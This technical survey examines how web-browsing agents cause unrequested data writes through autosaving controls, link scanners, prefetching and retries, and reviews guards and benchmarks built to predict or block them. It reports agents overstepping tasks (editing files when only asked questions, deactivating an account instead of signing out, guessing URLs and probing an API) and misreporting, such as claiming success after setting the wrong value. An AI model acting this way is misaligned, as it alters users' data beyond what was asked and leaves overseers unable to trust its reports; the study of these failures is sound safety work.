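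Even a HEAD request, which returns no content, can use up a link. *Corporate email sign up*, in the documentation for the sign-in library Auth.js, explains that Safe Links sends a HEAD request to each link in an email. The library then uses up the invitation token, so the user who later clicks the link gets an error. A site can avoid this by ignoring HEAD requests, unless the scanner sends a GET. Maksym, in *Safelink process with Microsoft outlook*, reported the same problem with links for unblocking accounts.

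A more reliable solution is for the link to open a page with a button, and for the site to act only when someone presses it. Many mailing lists adopted this for unsubscribing. Levine and Herkula explain that anti-spam software often fetches every address in an email's headers, including the one for unsubscribing, and that the sender can't tell these requests from a person's. But people who find it hard to unsubscribe because of the extra step may report the email as junk, and mail services are then more likely to put the sender's other messages in the junk folder. A mail program with its own "Unsubscribe" button also can't be expected to find and press a button on each sender's page.

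Levine and Herkula's standard, known as RFC 8058, solves this by giving the two methods different effects at the same address. The sender includes two headers in the email, as in this invented example:

```
List-Unsubscribe: <https://news.example/leave/7f3ac91e>
List-Unsubscribe-Post: List-Unsubscribe=One-Click
```

A scanner that fetches the address with GET receives the confirmation page, and the subscription continues. When the user presses "Unsubscribe" in the mail program, the program sends a POST to the same address with the text "List-Unsubscribe=One-Click" in its body, and the sender removes the user from the list without asking for confirmation. The request must not include cookies, so the address itself has to identify both the recipient and the list. The sender must sign the two headers cryptographically. It must also not redirect the POST, because many browsers have turned redirected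 POSTs into GETs.

Under RFC 8058, a mail program must not send the unsubscribe POST without the user's consent, but the standard doesn't specify how to obtain it. The same rule suits an agent that manages a mailbox. A user who asks which newsletters they receive hasn't consented to unsubscribing from any of them. The standard covers only the unsubscribe address in the email's headers, so a link in the body may still unsubscribe the user on a GET.

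### Prefetching and prerendering in current browsers

Browsers now do some of what the Web Accelerator did, but the site decides which pages they may load in advance. The site lists their addresses or patterns in speculation rules, which Chrome, Edge and Opera support. WordPress reported in March 2025 that more than 8% of page visits in Chrome relied on these rules.

The rules allow two kinds of loading. Prefetching downloads the page with a single GET request but doesn't run its scripts. Prerendering loads the whole page in an invisible tab and runs its scripts.

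| | Sends a GET for the page | Runs the page's scripts before the user opens it | Sec-Purpose header |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefetch | Yes | No | prefetch |
| Prerender | Yes | Yes | prefetch;prerender |

MDN warns against prefetching any address where the server's response to a GET has an unwanted effect, such as signing the user out or using up a free article. These addresses are also unsafe to prerender. Prerendering is also risky if the page's scripts record an advertisement as seen, or change the application's data as though the user had already done something. A page whose script locks a record is therefore safe to prefetch but not to prerender. To find unsafe addresses, MDN suggests that developers check their site's robots.txt file, which lists the pages that search engines should not crawl.

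A server can recognise these requests by the Sec-Purpose header. According to http.dev, it replaces a series of older headers that began with Firefox's X-Moz, and its "Sec-" prefix prevents scripts from faking it. In *Intent to Ship*, Chromestatus (2025) announced that Chrome would also send it for an older kind of prefetching that used only the previous header. The server can refuse the request with an error code such as 503, but MDN generally prefers to let the page load and delay the change until the user sees the page. A script can check whether the page is prerendering and, if so, wait for the prerenderingchange event, which fires when the user opens the page.

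WordPress takes further precautions. By default, it prefetches a page only when the user starts to click the link, so a visit almost always follows. It also excludes URLs that contain a question mark, much as Google did in 2005, but developers must separately exclude any other URLs that trigger actions. It turns prefetching off for signed-in users, the group that lost data because of the Web Accelerator.

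These safeguards don't help when an agent opens a page. The browser then sends an ordinary request without the Sec-Purpose header, and the server treats it as a person's visit. An agent can also trigger prefetching by accident, because some sites' rules start it when the pointer rests on a link. On such a site, an agent that moves the pointer across a menu may fetch an address it never opens.

### Incidental and consequential writes

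Many of these writes are trivial. thoughtbot's *HTTP safety doesn't happen by accident* explains that automated programs can use safe methods to identify requests they can reasonably make without causing damage. But the HTTP standard allows a safe request to add an entry to an access log or charge an advertising account, so a safe method doesn't indicate how much an effect matters to the people affected.

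In a 1995 message to the group standardising HTTP, Kaphan, who worked at Amazon, proposed narrowing the definition of a side effect to an effect on the server's later behaviour that users or their software could detect. This excludes log entries and the dates files were last opened. Kaphan admitted that the distinction was fuzzy, since someone could write a program that made payments based on those dates.

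It is more useful to call a write consequential only if the user or another person can detect it and relies on what it changed, and incidental otherwise. Detection alone is too broad a test because it would count an extra entry in a shop's list of recently viewed products, which the user can see but hardly anyone minds.

| Write | Who can detect it | What they rely on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
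| Access log entry | The site's operator | Usually no single entry | Incidental |
| Recently viewed product | The user | Usually nothing | Incidental |
| Message marked as read | The user | Unread messages as reminders | Consequential |
| Read receipt | The sender | Knowing whether the user has read the message | Consequential |
| Profile-view notice | The profile's owner | Knowing who is interested | Consequential |
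| Free article used up | The user | Having articles left | Consequential |
| Edit lock | Colleagues | Being able to edit the record | Consequential while it lasts |
| Empty private draft | The user | Usually nothing | Incidental |
| Click on an advertisement | The advertiser | The advertising budget | Consequential |

The last row differs from the standard's treatment because the advertiser pays for the click whether or not the browser is accountable for it. One click costs little, but an agent can make hundreds. Repetition can also make an incidental write consequential. A single visit barely affects a page-view counter, but if an agent reopens a flat's listing 300 times to watch for a price cut, the seller may conclude that demand is high and keep the price up.

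Whether a consequential write is a side effect depends on the task. If a user asks an agent to sign in with an emailed link, using up the link is part of the task. If the user asks only who sent the email, the agent has no reason to open the link, and using it up would be a side effect.

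## How browsing agents set off hidden writes, and how often

Hidden writes depend on both how a page is built and what an agent does, and several common ways of looking for information can set them off.

### Ways of looking that also write

Agents often operate a control to find out what it contains. This is usually unnecessary with a standard HTML dropdown, because the accessibility tree lists the options even while the dropdown is closed. But many sites build their own dropdowns and load the options only when someone opens them, and some fields appear only after a particular selection. Agents that work from screenshots can have trouble even with standard dropdowns, because browsers draw the open list outside the page and a screenshot of the page may not include it. The agent may then step through the options with the arrow keys, reading them one at a time. If the page saves at every change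 event, it can save each option along the way.

Filtering a list can change a user's saved settings. Many business applications store the filter, the sort order or the visible columns as a preference, so that the list looks the same at the next sign-in. *Skim* (2026), which presents a system for making web agents faster, counts search, filtering, comparison and navigation as read-only steps, which is correct for a filter that lasts only while the page is open. Suppose an agent counts urgent tickets by filtering a support queue, and the site keeps the filter. The next morning the user sees 3 tickets instead of 40 and may leave the other 37 unanswered. If a team shares the view, everyone sees the shortened list.

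An agent may also open a record for editing to read a detail that the ordinary view leaves out, such as a customer's tax number. Doing so may create a draft or a lock, and a misplaced click on the editing page can change the record.

Typing to test a field carries a similar risk. An agent that is unsure whether a box accepts free text or offers suggestions may type a few letters to find out. Automation commands that fill a field normally replace everything in it, so the test can overwrite a colleague's note, and an autosaving page then saves the test text in its place.

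When a site responds slowly, an agent may click again, which may create a second record. Zecchini (2026), in *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix*, notes that an agent may retry before giving up and never report the cause. The site's owner is unlikely to notice the problem either, because an agent that retries a form eleven times can look like one unusually persistent visitor.

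Backtracking also repeats writes. To back out of a bad course of action, an agent may reload an earlier page and replay the steps that followed. If one of those steps was a click on "New invoice", and the site creates an invoice at that click, an agent that backtracks three times leaves four invoices. Each replay restores the same screen, so the agent sees no sign of the extra invoices.

### What automation commands do to the page

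The model chooses an action, and an automation library such as Playwright or Selenium carries it out in the browser. The exact command used determines which events the page receives.

| Command | What the tool does | Events that can trigger a save |
|---|---|---|
| Fill a field | Focuses the field and replaces its text | Input; later change and blur, when the focus moves |
| Type slowly | Enters one character at a time | Key events and input for each character |
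| Type and submit | Enters the text, then presses Enter | As above, and often the form's submission |
| Select an option | Sets the value of the dropdown | Input and change |
| Set a checkbox to a value | Clicks only if the box is in the other state | Click, input and change, or none |
| Click a checkbox | Reverses the current state | Click, input and change |

Playwright's typing command for agents presses Enter only on request, but WebVoyager, a research agent that many later systems build on, pressed it automatically after typing. Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues (2026) removed the automatic Enter from their version of WebVoyager in *WEBSP-EVAL*, a test of agents on security and privacy settings, because it could accidentally submit a form on pages such as Docker's page for creating access tokens.

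The delay between filling a text field and its change event can hide the cause of a save. Suppose an agent fills in a comment box, nothing happens, and the agent then clicks a "History" tab. The click takes focus away from the comment box, the change event fires, and the page saves the comment. In the agent's action log, the save follows a click on an unrelated tab.

Playwright also has a command that fills several fields, including checkboxes and dropdowns, in one call. This saves time, but the agent doesn't see the page between fields. If the first selection saves immediately, the tool may change four more fields before the agent sees the page again.

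When the task ends, the tool usually closes the tab or the whole browser, and a page that saves as it closes may then send whatever the agent left in its fields. If the tool instead kills the browser's process, the page can't run any more code and the unsaved edits are lost. Sites use the beforeunload event to warn people about leaving with unsaved changes, but some libraries skip its handlers by default when they close a page, so the warning may never appear during an agent's run.

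### Why the agent misses the write

An agent can't assume that an action will do what it did last time. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), the same action on a website can have different consequences depending on the sign-in, the session's history, delayed updates and changes made by other services. The paper adds that no single view of a page is complete, since screenshots miss some of what the page's structure contains and the accessibility tree misses some of what is visible.

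Even when a page announces a save, the agent may miss the notice because it appears between screenshots. Suppose the agent selects an option and the tool takes a screenshot a tenth of a second later. The server responds after half a second, and the page shows "Saved" for three seconds. The model needs eight seconds to choose its next action, and the tool takes the next screenshot after that, so neither screenshot shows the notice.

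The agent writes its final report from the actions and observations in its history. If none of them shows a save, the report may state that nothing changed, and the user has little reason to doubt it. Reports can be wrong even about what the screen shows. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), which collects agent runs reviewed by experts, describes an agent that failed several times to apply a search filter and then stated that it had succeeded. A second model judging the run repeated the claim.

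Agents also misjudge whether a page saves changes by itself. In one of the runs by Ramesh and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro switched off two communication settings on the games site Steam but never scrolled down to the "Save Changes" button, so the site kept neither change. The agent had treated the page as though it saved by itself. The opposite mistake, treating a page that saves by itself as though it had a save button, produces a hidden write.

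*EnvOS* (2026), a method for testing agents on information that changes during a task, scores each valid run by the final record that the application stored, rather than by what the screen shows or what the agent reports.

### Unrequested writes in tasks that only ask for information

No published study appears to measure how often browsing agents cause hidden writes during read-only tasks. Existing studies count requests that agents sent deliberately, side effects that a reviewer could notice, or errors in tasks that did ask for a change. Their rates show that agents exceed or misread instructions, but can't be used to estimate how often hidden writes occur. Tests on real websites don't measure this either. *ClawBench* (2026) blocks the one request that would irreversibly complete each task, and acknowledges that the rest of the browsing can still have side effects.

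The closest measurement is in an appendix to *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares three kinds of agent on 729 tasks in ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext, which companies use for IT support, software development and business administration, respectively. The terminal agent wrote its own commands to the platform's programming interface, the tool-use agent chose from a list of predefined operations, and the web agent used the browser. Each ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

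Some of the tasks asked only for information, so any write was unrequested. The terminal agent attempted a write in 9 of 465 runs of these tasks (1.9%), and the tool-use agent did so in 2 of 466 (0.4%). In the clearest case, the task was to read the token for an RSS feed, a secret string that lets a feed reader fetch a user's updates. With three of the four models, an agent tried to replace the token, which would normally stop any feed reader still using the old one from fetching updates.

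Bechard and colleagues could not calculate a rate for the web agent because their log records a click that submits a form the same way as a click that opens a menu, so it can't separate writes from reads. The other two agents reached the server without a web page, so no page scripts could save something unasked. Those two rates therefore measure how often an agent chose to write when it should have read. A browsing agent can make the same mistake, but it can also set off writes unintentionally through page scripts.

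Retries were common in the same audit. The terminal agent sent two or more writes to the same address in 61.8% of its tasks, and the platforms refused 31% of its write attempts. But duplicates were rare. In 200 runs of ServiceNow tasks that each asked for one new record, the terminal agent created a second record in two runs, and the tool-use agent never did. A terminal agent can avoid duplicates more easily because it receives the server's response to each request and can read the error. A browsing agent that sees an unchanged page can't tell a refused request from a slow one.

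Agents that edit software overstep more often. For *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took the openings of 100 real programming sessions and had another model continue each one as the user. In one test, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change. Kimi K3 still changed files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When asked how feasible an idea was, DeepSeek's agent replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally."

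A model made these judgments, and a human reviewer agreed with it on only 7 of 10 sampled cases. In the other three, the agent had edited comments or documentation, which the test's rules counted as changes but the reviewer did not. The agent's edits were deliberate, so they were not hidden writes, and a coding agent may be more likely to edit than a browsing agent. Still, the result suggests that phrasing a task as a question doesn't reliably keep an agent from acting on it.

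### Side effects that reviewers could see

Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs of browser agents using four models, GPT-4o (November 2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL, on 351 tasks from five benchmarks. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and stated reasoning of each run. They recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it performed unnecessary actions that could lead to unintended side effects, and whether it looped without making progress.

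The published scores of the automatic judges imply how many runs the experts flagged for side effects in the main test set of 1,106.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Runs | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | Finding information on live websites | 108 | 3 | 2.8% |
| WorkArena | Single steps in ServiceNow | 64 | 2 | 3.1% |
| WorkArena++ | Longer workflows in ServiceNow | 348 | 18 | 5.2% |
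| WebArena | Mixed tasks on copies of common kinds of site | 310 | 21 | 6.8% |
| VisualWebArena | Shopping, forums and small ads, with images | 276 | 28 | 10.1% |
| All | | 1,106 | 72 | 6.5% |

AssistantBench is the closest to read-only work and has the lowest share, although three runs are too few for a firm rate. The figures may overestimate actual side effects, because the experts flagged actions that *could* have side effects, whether or not anything changed on the server. They may also be too low, because the experts worked mainly from what the agent had seen and could have missed a dropdown that saved silently.

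By the same calculation, the experts found loops in 584 runs, or 53%. Looping through harmless clicks only wastes time, but if a step in the loop saves something, each pass may save it again. All four models are now old, and newer ones may loop much less.

Automatic judges were poor at finding the side effects. GPT-4o, given the final accessibility tree, caught 66 of the 72 flagged runs, but it raised the alarm on about 860 runs. Only 7.7% of its alarms were correct, barely better than the 6.5% for a judge that flags every run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more selective. With the final screenshot, 14.1% of its alarms were correct, but it missed 40 of the 72 runs. Both models did far better on loops, which are visible in the list of actions, than on side effects, which a judge can recognise only by knowing what an action did. They caught at least 94% of loops, and about four in five of their loop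 alarms were correct.

Success scores don't reveal side effects either, because most benchmarks check only that the requested result exists. Bechard and colleagues found that one of their two duplicate records still counted as a success, since the check tested only whether a matching record existed. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) tested this weakness directly by hand-editing a benchmark's own correct solutions so that they also filled in a field the task hadn't mentioned. The checking program passed all 36 edited runs. Since such programs also supply the rewards for training agents, an agent that makes stray changes can earn the same reward as one that doesn't.

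Writing better checks in advance is difficult. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) argues that nobody can list beforehand every way a task might go wrong. It recommends a separate review of each run that looks only for unrequested effects, such as extra items in a shopping cart. That review still depends on what the run's screenshots show.

### Switches and checkboxes in account settings

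Account settings are a good place to look for accidental changes because they are mostly switches, and many save immediately. Ramesh and colleagues tested eight models on 200 task variants across 28 live websites, using accounts they had created for the tests. The tasks required agents to apply a particular setting, such as turning off marketing emails, so the failure rates show how well agents understand the controls, but not how often they change a setting they were only supposed to read.

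The table below covers the runs in which the instruction didn't explain where to find the setting. A panel of three models judged the results and agreed with human reviewers in 95.5% of a sample.

| Model | Failures due to a switch, of 98 tasks | Failures due to a checkbox, of 40 tasks | Tasks solved from both starting positions, of 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 | 6 | 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 20 |
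| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45 | 15 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49 | 19 | 18 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49 | 17 | 10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64 | 23 | 4 |

GPT-5 mini's low numbers are misleading because the first two columns leave out the 81 of 200 tasks on which it ran out of time or steps. The table omits Claude Haiku 4.5 because the study attributes none of the model's failures to a control, though it failed 25 tasks outright. Links caused failures far less often than switches. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed because of a switch in half of the tasks that involved one, but because of a link in only 20 of 172.

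The last column comes from 62 tasks that Ramesh and colleagues ran twice, once with the settings on and once with them off. Most of these tasks asked the agent to turn something off, so an agent that found it already off should have left it alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 19 tasks only when the settings started on and 8 only when they started off. The researchers conclude that models tend to act even when the setting is already right. Five of the eight models fit that pattern, while Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Gemma 3 leaned slightly the other way.

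The researchers also examined a sample of failed runs by hand. In 94 of them, the agent did the opposite of what the task required, for example by turning on a setting it should have turned off. In 76 of those 94, the agent also counted its actions as a success. This is worse for a user who relies on the final report than a failure reported as one, because the setting is now wrong and the report describes it as right.

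The most serious error involved a button. Asked to sign out of Pinterest, Gemini 2.5 Flash deactivated the account.

### Rare and serious failures

Averages are a poor guide to the worst that an agent might do. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, searched for severe cases with a system called AutoElicit. It starts with ordinary tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. A model proposes a harm that could plausibly occur during the task and rewords the instruction slightly to make that harm more likely, while keeping the request innocent. An agent then carries out the instruction, and the system uses the result to revise the wording again. In one case, the user wanted a restricted account for remote access, and the agent enabled password logins for the whole machine, which weakened its security.

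With Claude 4.5 Haiku, the search produced a harm from up to 72.5% of its starting points in tasks about the operating system and 60.8% in tasks involving several applications. These percentages measure how often the search succeeds, so they are almost no guide to how often the harm occurs in normal use. Jones and colleagues also count only harms that the agent's reasoning shows it pursued on purpose, which excludes plain mistakes such as clicking Delete instead of Save. A hidden write usually falls outside that definition, since the agent doesn't know that it is writing.

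A smaller experiment shows how an agent can go wrong when it meets an ordinary obstacle. In *Agents on a LEASH*, Michelson, Bibal and Minton (2026) wanted an agent to check whether papers submitted to a journal met its formal requirements. They didn't trust Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent (version 141), with an editor's account on the real submission site, so they tested it on a local copy with five sample papers. In one of three runs, Comet had trouble opening a PDF. It then visited six web addresses it had made up and tried an address of the site's programming interface.

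All six invented addresses led to "not found" pages, and the paper reports no damage and no accidental click on a button such as "Reject". Three runs are too few to establish a rate. The danger is that, on a site where opening certain addresses triggers an action, an agent with an editor's rights might have guessed one that rejects or deletes a submitted paper.

Michelson and colleagues consider a standard test for side effects an open problem. A single task can involve hundreds of small interactions, and showing that none of them did harm takes much closer monitoring than showing that the task succeeded. They also find it hard to distinguish a critical error from a harmless extra click, such as opening a dropdown. Even that click may not be harmless if the page sends a hidden write when the dropdown opens. A suitable test would give agents read-only tasks on sites that save changes without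 a save button, and compare the server's data before and after each run.

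## Predicting from the page whether an action will write

To avoid saving data during a read-only task, an agent needs a predictor that takes the page as the agent sees it and the proposed action, and estimates whether the action will change stored data. If the predictor misses a write, the agent changes the record. A false alarm makes the agent avoid a harmless control or interrupt the user unnecessarily, and a user who gets many unnecessary interruptions will probably stop reading them.

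### Agents that try several paths

The problem is especially serious for agents that try several courses of action. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that carries out up to five candidate actions from a page, scores the resulting pages with a language model, and continues from the most promising one. To try another branch, it resets the test site and repeats the steps that led there. This raised GPT-4o's success rate on the VisualWebArena benchmark from 18.9% to 26.4%. But the agent can explore up to 20 states before it commits to a path, so it carries out many actions on the site along paths it later abandons.

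A company can't reset its personnel database after every attempt. Koh and colleagues therefore wrote that agents on real sites should search only among non-destructive actions. They defined destructive actions as those that irreversibly change the site, such as placing an order. They suggested training a classifier to recognise such actions, writing rules by hand to keep agents off certain pages, or running the search in a simulation of the site.

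### WebOperator's rule and network check

WebOperator, the search agent from Dihan and colleagues, uses a broader definition, under which any action that changes stored state is destructive. Before acting, it applies a short rule:

1. If the user is not signed in, no action counts as destructive.
2. A click counts only if it lands on a button.
3. A button is exempt if it is disabled, opens a pop-up, or has a label such as "back", "search", "refresh" or "export".
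4. Any other button counts, and so does pressing Enter after filling in a field.
5. Everything else is safe, including links, dropdowns, checkboxes and typing without Enter.

The rule takes little compute because it needs no language model. WebOperator generally tries safe actions first and postpones the flagged ones. If its list of untried actions grows too long, it keeps only the most promising flagged action.

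After an action, WebOperator looks at the requests that the browser sent. It treats GET as a read, and POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE as a sign of a write. This check can be wrong in both directions, since sites send some searches by POST and perform some writes on a GET. In tests on WebArena, WebOperator confirmed only about 37% of the flagged actions as writes. Dihan and colleagues accept the false alarms to keep the rule quick. The 37% figure doesn't count the writes that the rule missed, which matter more for a read-only task.

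When the network check confirms a write, WebOperator resets its search tree, the record of pages it has visited and actions it could still try. It marks all earlier states as invalid and continues from the current page, which becomes the new root of the tree. The earlier states describe the site before the write, so returning to one might lead the agent to a record that no longer exists. The reset doesn't undo the write, so if the agent has just moved an employee to Finance, she remains in Finance.

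With GPT-4o, WebOperator completed 54.6% of WebArena's 812 tasks. In a separate test on 155 tasks, adding both destructive-action handling and a faster way to return to earlier pages left the success rate unchanged at 51.6%. Success scores like these don't measure side effects.

### Where the rule fails under autosave

On the employee page from the earlier example, the agent proposes selecting "Finance" to find out which departments are available. The rule classifies this as safe because it is a dropdown selection. WebOperator favours safe actions, so it may try Finance, Logistics and Sales early in the search, and the page saves each selection. The same rule would flag a "Show details" button that only unfolds some text, making the agent less likely to try it.

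The network check can detect the PATCH request that follows the first selection, but only after the request has triggered an email to payroll and removed the signatures from the pay rise. On a page that saves 30 seconds after an edit, the request may go out while the agent is doing something else, so the check could miss it or attribute it to an unrelated action, such as scrolling.

A missed write also undermines the way WebOperator returns to earlier pages. It opens a second browser tab, loads the nearest page that it can reach by address, and repeats the steps from there. Along the way, it compares the new page with its stored copy, and if they don't match, it closes the tab and abandons the attempt. Dihan and colleagues describe this as leaving the main environment unchanged. The first tab is unchanged, but the repeated steps may have changed data on the server.

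Suppose the employee page saves after a delay, and the network check has missed two changes, from Sales to Finance and back. The search returns to the branch in which the agent had selected Finance. The agent opens the employee page in the second tab, finds "Sales" as expected, and selects Finance again. Every comparison succeeds, and the server receives a third change of department. Both tabs use the same session and database, so closing the second tab can't undo the change. If the page saves when it closes, closing the tab may itself send the request.

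WebOperator also opens a second tab to test whether a proposed address exists. The tab shares the user's session so that pages behind a login will load. If a GET request to the address deletes or approves something, the test will perform that action.

Dihan and colleagues call this method of going back a reliable backup for when their rule fails. It makes the agent less likely to continue its search from the wrong page, but it doesn't protect the data. For that, the agent would need to practise on a separate copy of the site with its own database.

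### Learning from labelled actions

A model can also learn to recognize risky actions from examples. For *WebGuard*, Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) collected 4,939 actions from 193 websites and asked trained annotators to give each one a risk level.

| Level | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Trivial effects that change no lasting state | Typing a review without submitting it, following a link |
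| LOW | Minor, reversible effects on the user alone | Logging out, adding an item to a cart |
| HIGH | Significant or irreversible effects, possibly on others | Posting a review, sending an email, deleting an account |

The researchers gave general models the definitions and a page, as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree, and asked them to rate a proposed action. They also trained small versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, on part of the data. The table below shows results for social and entertainment sites, which they kept out of the training data. The general models in the table used the accessibility tree, and both versions of Qwen used screenshots.

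| Model | Correct level | HIGH actions recognised | LOW actions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.5% | 55.9% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 41.3% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 61.2% | 40.5% | 78.2% |
| o3 | 68.1% | 32.4% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 38.3% | 22.3% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on WebGuard | 75.2% | 66.8% | 87.5% |

Across all four test sets, training raised the small model's accuracy from 37% to 80%, and the share of HIGH actions it recognised from 20% to 76%, according to the paper's abstract. The introduction gives the last figure as over 80%, which matches a simple average of the four sets. The paper also reports that general models stayed below 60% accuracy, but in its detailed results, o3 with the accessibility tree averages about 62% when the sets are weighted by size. Even with these discrepancies, the small model with suitable training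 beat much larger models without it. All of these models are now old, and current ones may do better.

Even the trained model missed a third of the HIGH actions on unfamiliar kinds of site. Zheng and colleagues consider 95% recognition too low for payments or legal commitments, since one risky action in 20 would go undetected.

Zheng and colleagues analyzed the remaining errors and found models judging an action by its surroundings or its label. In a passport application, a model rated ticking an acknowledgement box as risky, although nothing would happen until the user submitted the form. In another case, a model rated a "Checkout" button as HIGH, although it only opened the next step of a booking. The researchers conclude that the models don't understand well enough how actions change a site.

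The labels are unreliable for hidden writes. Typing a review without submitting it is SAFE only if the page doesn't save what the user types. Annotators had up to an hour to explore each site, and to avoid doing harm they carried out an action only when they were unsure of its risk. Every action they left unlabelled counted as SAFE. An annotator has little reason to be unsure about an ordinary-looking dropdown, so one that saves silently could be counted as SAFE, and a model trained on that data would learn to allow it.

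WebGuard also measures the severity of an action, but a read-only task requires knowing whether the action writes at all. For such a task, a user would have to set the guard to stop LOW actions as well as HIGH ones. The published scores don't show how often the models mistook LOW actions for SAFE ones, which would let a write through.

### Predicting what happens next

A system can predict an action's consequences before rating its risk. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as a "world model", which predicts how an environment will respond. The model receives the accessibility tree, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan and recent steps, and a list of safety policies. It predicts the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, and identifies any policy the action would violate. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent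 receives an explanation and must propose a different action.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with a GPT-4o agent on two safety benchmarks. On OS-Harm, which covers desktop tasks, the share of runs that complied with the policies rose from 87% to 99%. On WASP, which hides malicious instructions in web pages, it rose from 54.8% to 97.6%. The agent also completed more tasks on both. But neither benchmark tests autosave, and SafePred's short-term prediction covers only immediate, observable changes to the interface. On the employee page, it could correctly predict that the box will read "Finance" without predicting whether the server's record will change too.

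A save may also set off other changes, so an agent needs to predict more than the save itself. *World of Workflows* (2026) tests whether models can predict these changes in a copy of ServiceNow with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows. It reports that leading models consistently failed to predict the invisible effects that spread from one record to others, and broke rules without noticing. A model could therefore predict the change of department and still miss that the approval will restart.

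More prediction doesn't reliably make agents safer, either. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared agents that had no predictions, those that could consult them as advice, and those that needed a favourable prediction before each action. In office-style digital tasks, optional advice lowered the safety score of two of the four models. Mandatory checks raised it for all four, but often had drawbacks. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 72.5 to 78.3, while its task completion fell from 89.8 to 85.2. The checks also used about six times as many tokens, the units of text that models process. In simulated household tasks, the effect on safety was mixed.

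Zhao and colleagues found that models could be accurate overall and still miss many risky steps, because most steps are harmless. Predictions were less reliable the further ahead they extended. Some of the safety gains persisted when the researchers corrupted the predictions, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from making the agent reconsider, regardless of the prediction's content.

### Valid actions with unauthorised results

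An action can suit the task but still have a result the user didn't authorise, because of something already set on the page. Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Before Acting, Change the State*, give the example of an agent that proceeds to checkout, as the user asked, after the shop has added a warranty to the cart. A guard that checks only the click on "Checkout" has no basis for blocking it. Their system, Veer, tries to remove the warranty first and then lets the agent continue.

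Veer determines what the user has authorised from the user's instruction, and nothing on a website can extend that. Before each action, it predicts the result from the current page and its record of earlier steps. If the result would be unauthorised, Veer identifies the setting responsible and plans how to correct it without losing the agent's progress. It checks the page after each corrective step and then returns control to the agent. If it can't determine whether an action is authorised, it looks for more evidence and holds the action back if it finds too little.

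The researchers tested Veer on pages designed to trick users, for example with preselected extras or misleading consent requests. The table shows how often the agent completed the task without falling for a trick.

| Test | No defence | SafePred | Veer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrickyArena, one trick | 60.2% | 63.6% | 85.2% |
| TrickyArena, several tricks | 38.2% | 36.8% | 67.6% |
| WebDecept | 28.6% | 38.7% | 41.0% |

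SafePred did much worse here than in its own tests, so success against one kind of danger is weak evidence of success against another. The same caution applies to Veer, which nobody appears to have tested on autosave. Most of Veer's advantage came from correcting the page. With a version that only blocked unauthorised actions, the agent safely completed 50% of the single-trick tasks, fewer than it did with no defence.

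In some of these tasks, the user only wanted information. One user asked for the date of a flu shot, and the agent was about to give broad consent to the use of health data. Veer declined the consent, and the agent then found the date.

The idea also applies to some hidden writes. Clicking "Next employee" is a valid way to read through records, but if an earlier edit is unsaved, leaving the page may save it. A guard that remembers the edit could discard it before the agent moves on. But once the page has saved the edit, Veer's approach can do harm, because a correction is often a write too. Of the 42 corrective actions in the single-trick test, 20 switched something off and 6 saved settings. Yang and colleagues also exclude effects that depend entirely on hidden server data, since Veer can act only on what the page shows.

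### Identical controls with different code

Two "Department" dropdowns with the same options and the same HTML can differ only in their scripts:

```
// Page A: re-sorts a list in the browser
department.onchange = () => sortList(department.value);

// Page B: saves to the personnel database
department.onchange = () => saveDepartment(department.value);
```

A predictor that sees only the screenshot or the accessibility tree must give the same answer for both pages, so it is wrong about one of them. If one in ten such dropdowns saves, a predictor that always predicts "safe" is right 90% of the time and misses every write. A better model can't solve this without more evidence. The same problem arises with text fields. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested how well drafts survive in a form whose text areas ranged from never saving to saving on every input, although the text stayed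 in the browser.

A note on the page saying that changes save automatically is strong evidence that an edit will trigger a write. A Save button suggests that edits are saved only when it is clicked, though Dynamics shows one even when autosave is on. A model may also recognise the software and know how it usually behaves, but companies configure the same product differently.

When the page doesn't show whether a control writes, the prediction depends on what the predictor assumes about unfamiliar controls. WebOperator's rule treats anything it doesn't list as safe. Waghmare and Sufi do the opposite in their classifier for agents' tool calls, putting every unrecognised call in the least reversible class. They also warn that wording can mislead, because a database command that begins with SELECT, the usual word for reading, can still change data through a function it calls. On web pages, their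 default would prevent more hidden writes, but it would also stop the agent at most dropdowns that only sort or filter.

An agent could tell page A from page B by reading the script, but a site's code may run to thousands of compressed lines, and whether a handler saves can depend on a setting that the server sends later. Even a complete reading would show only that page B sends the new department to the server. The rule that restarts the approval of the pay rise is on the server, where the agent cannot read it through its browser.

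## Recognising and blocking write requests in network traffic

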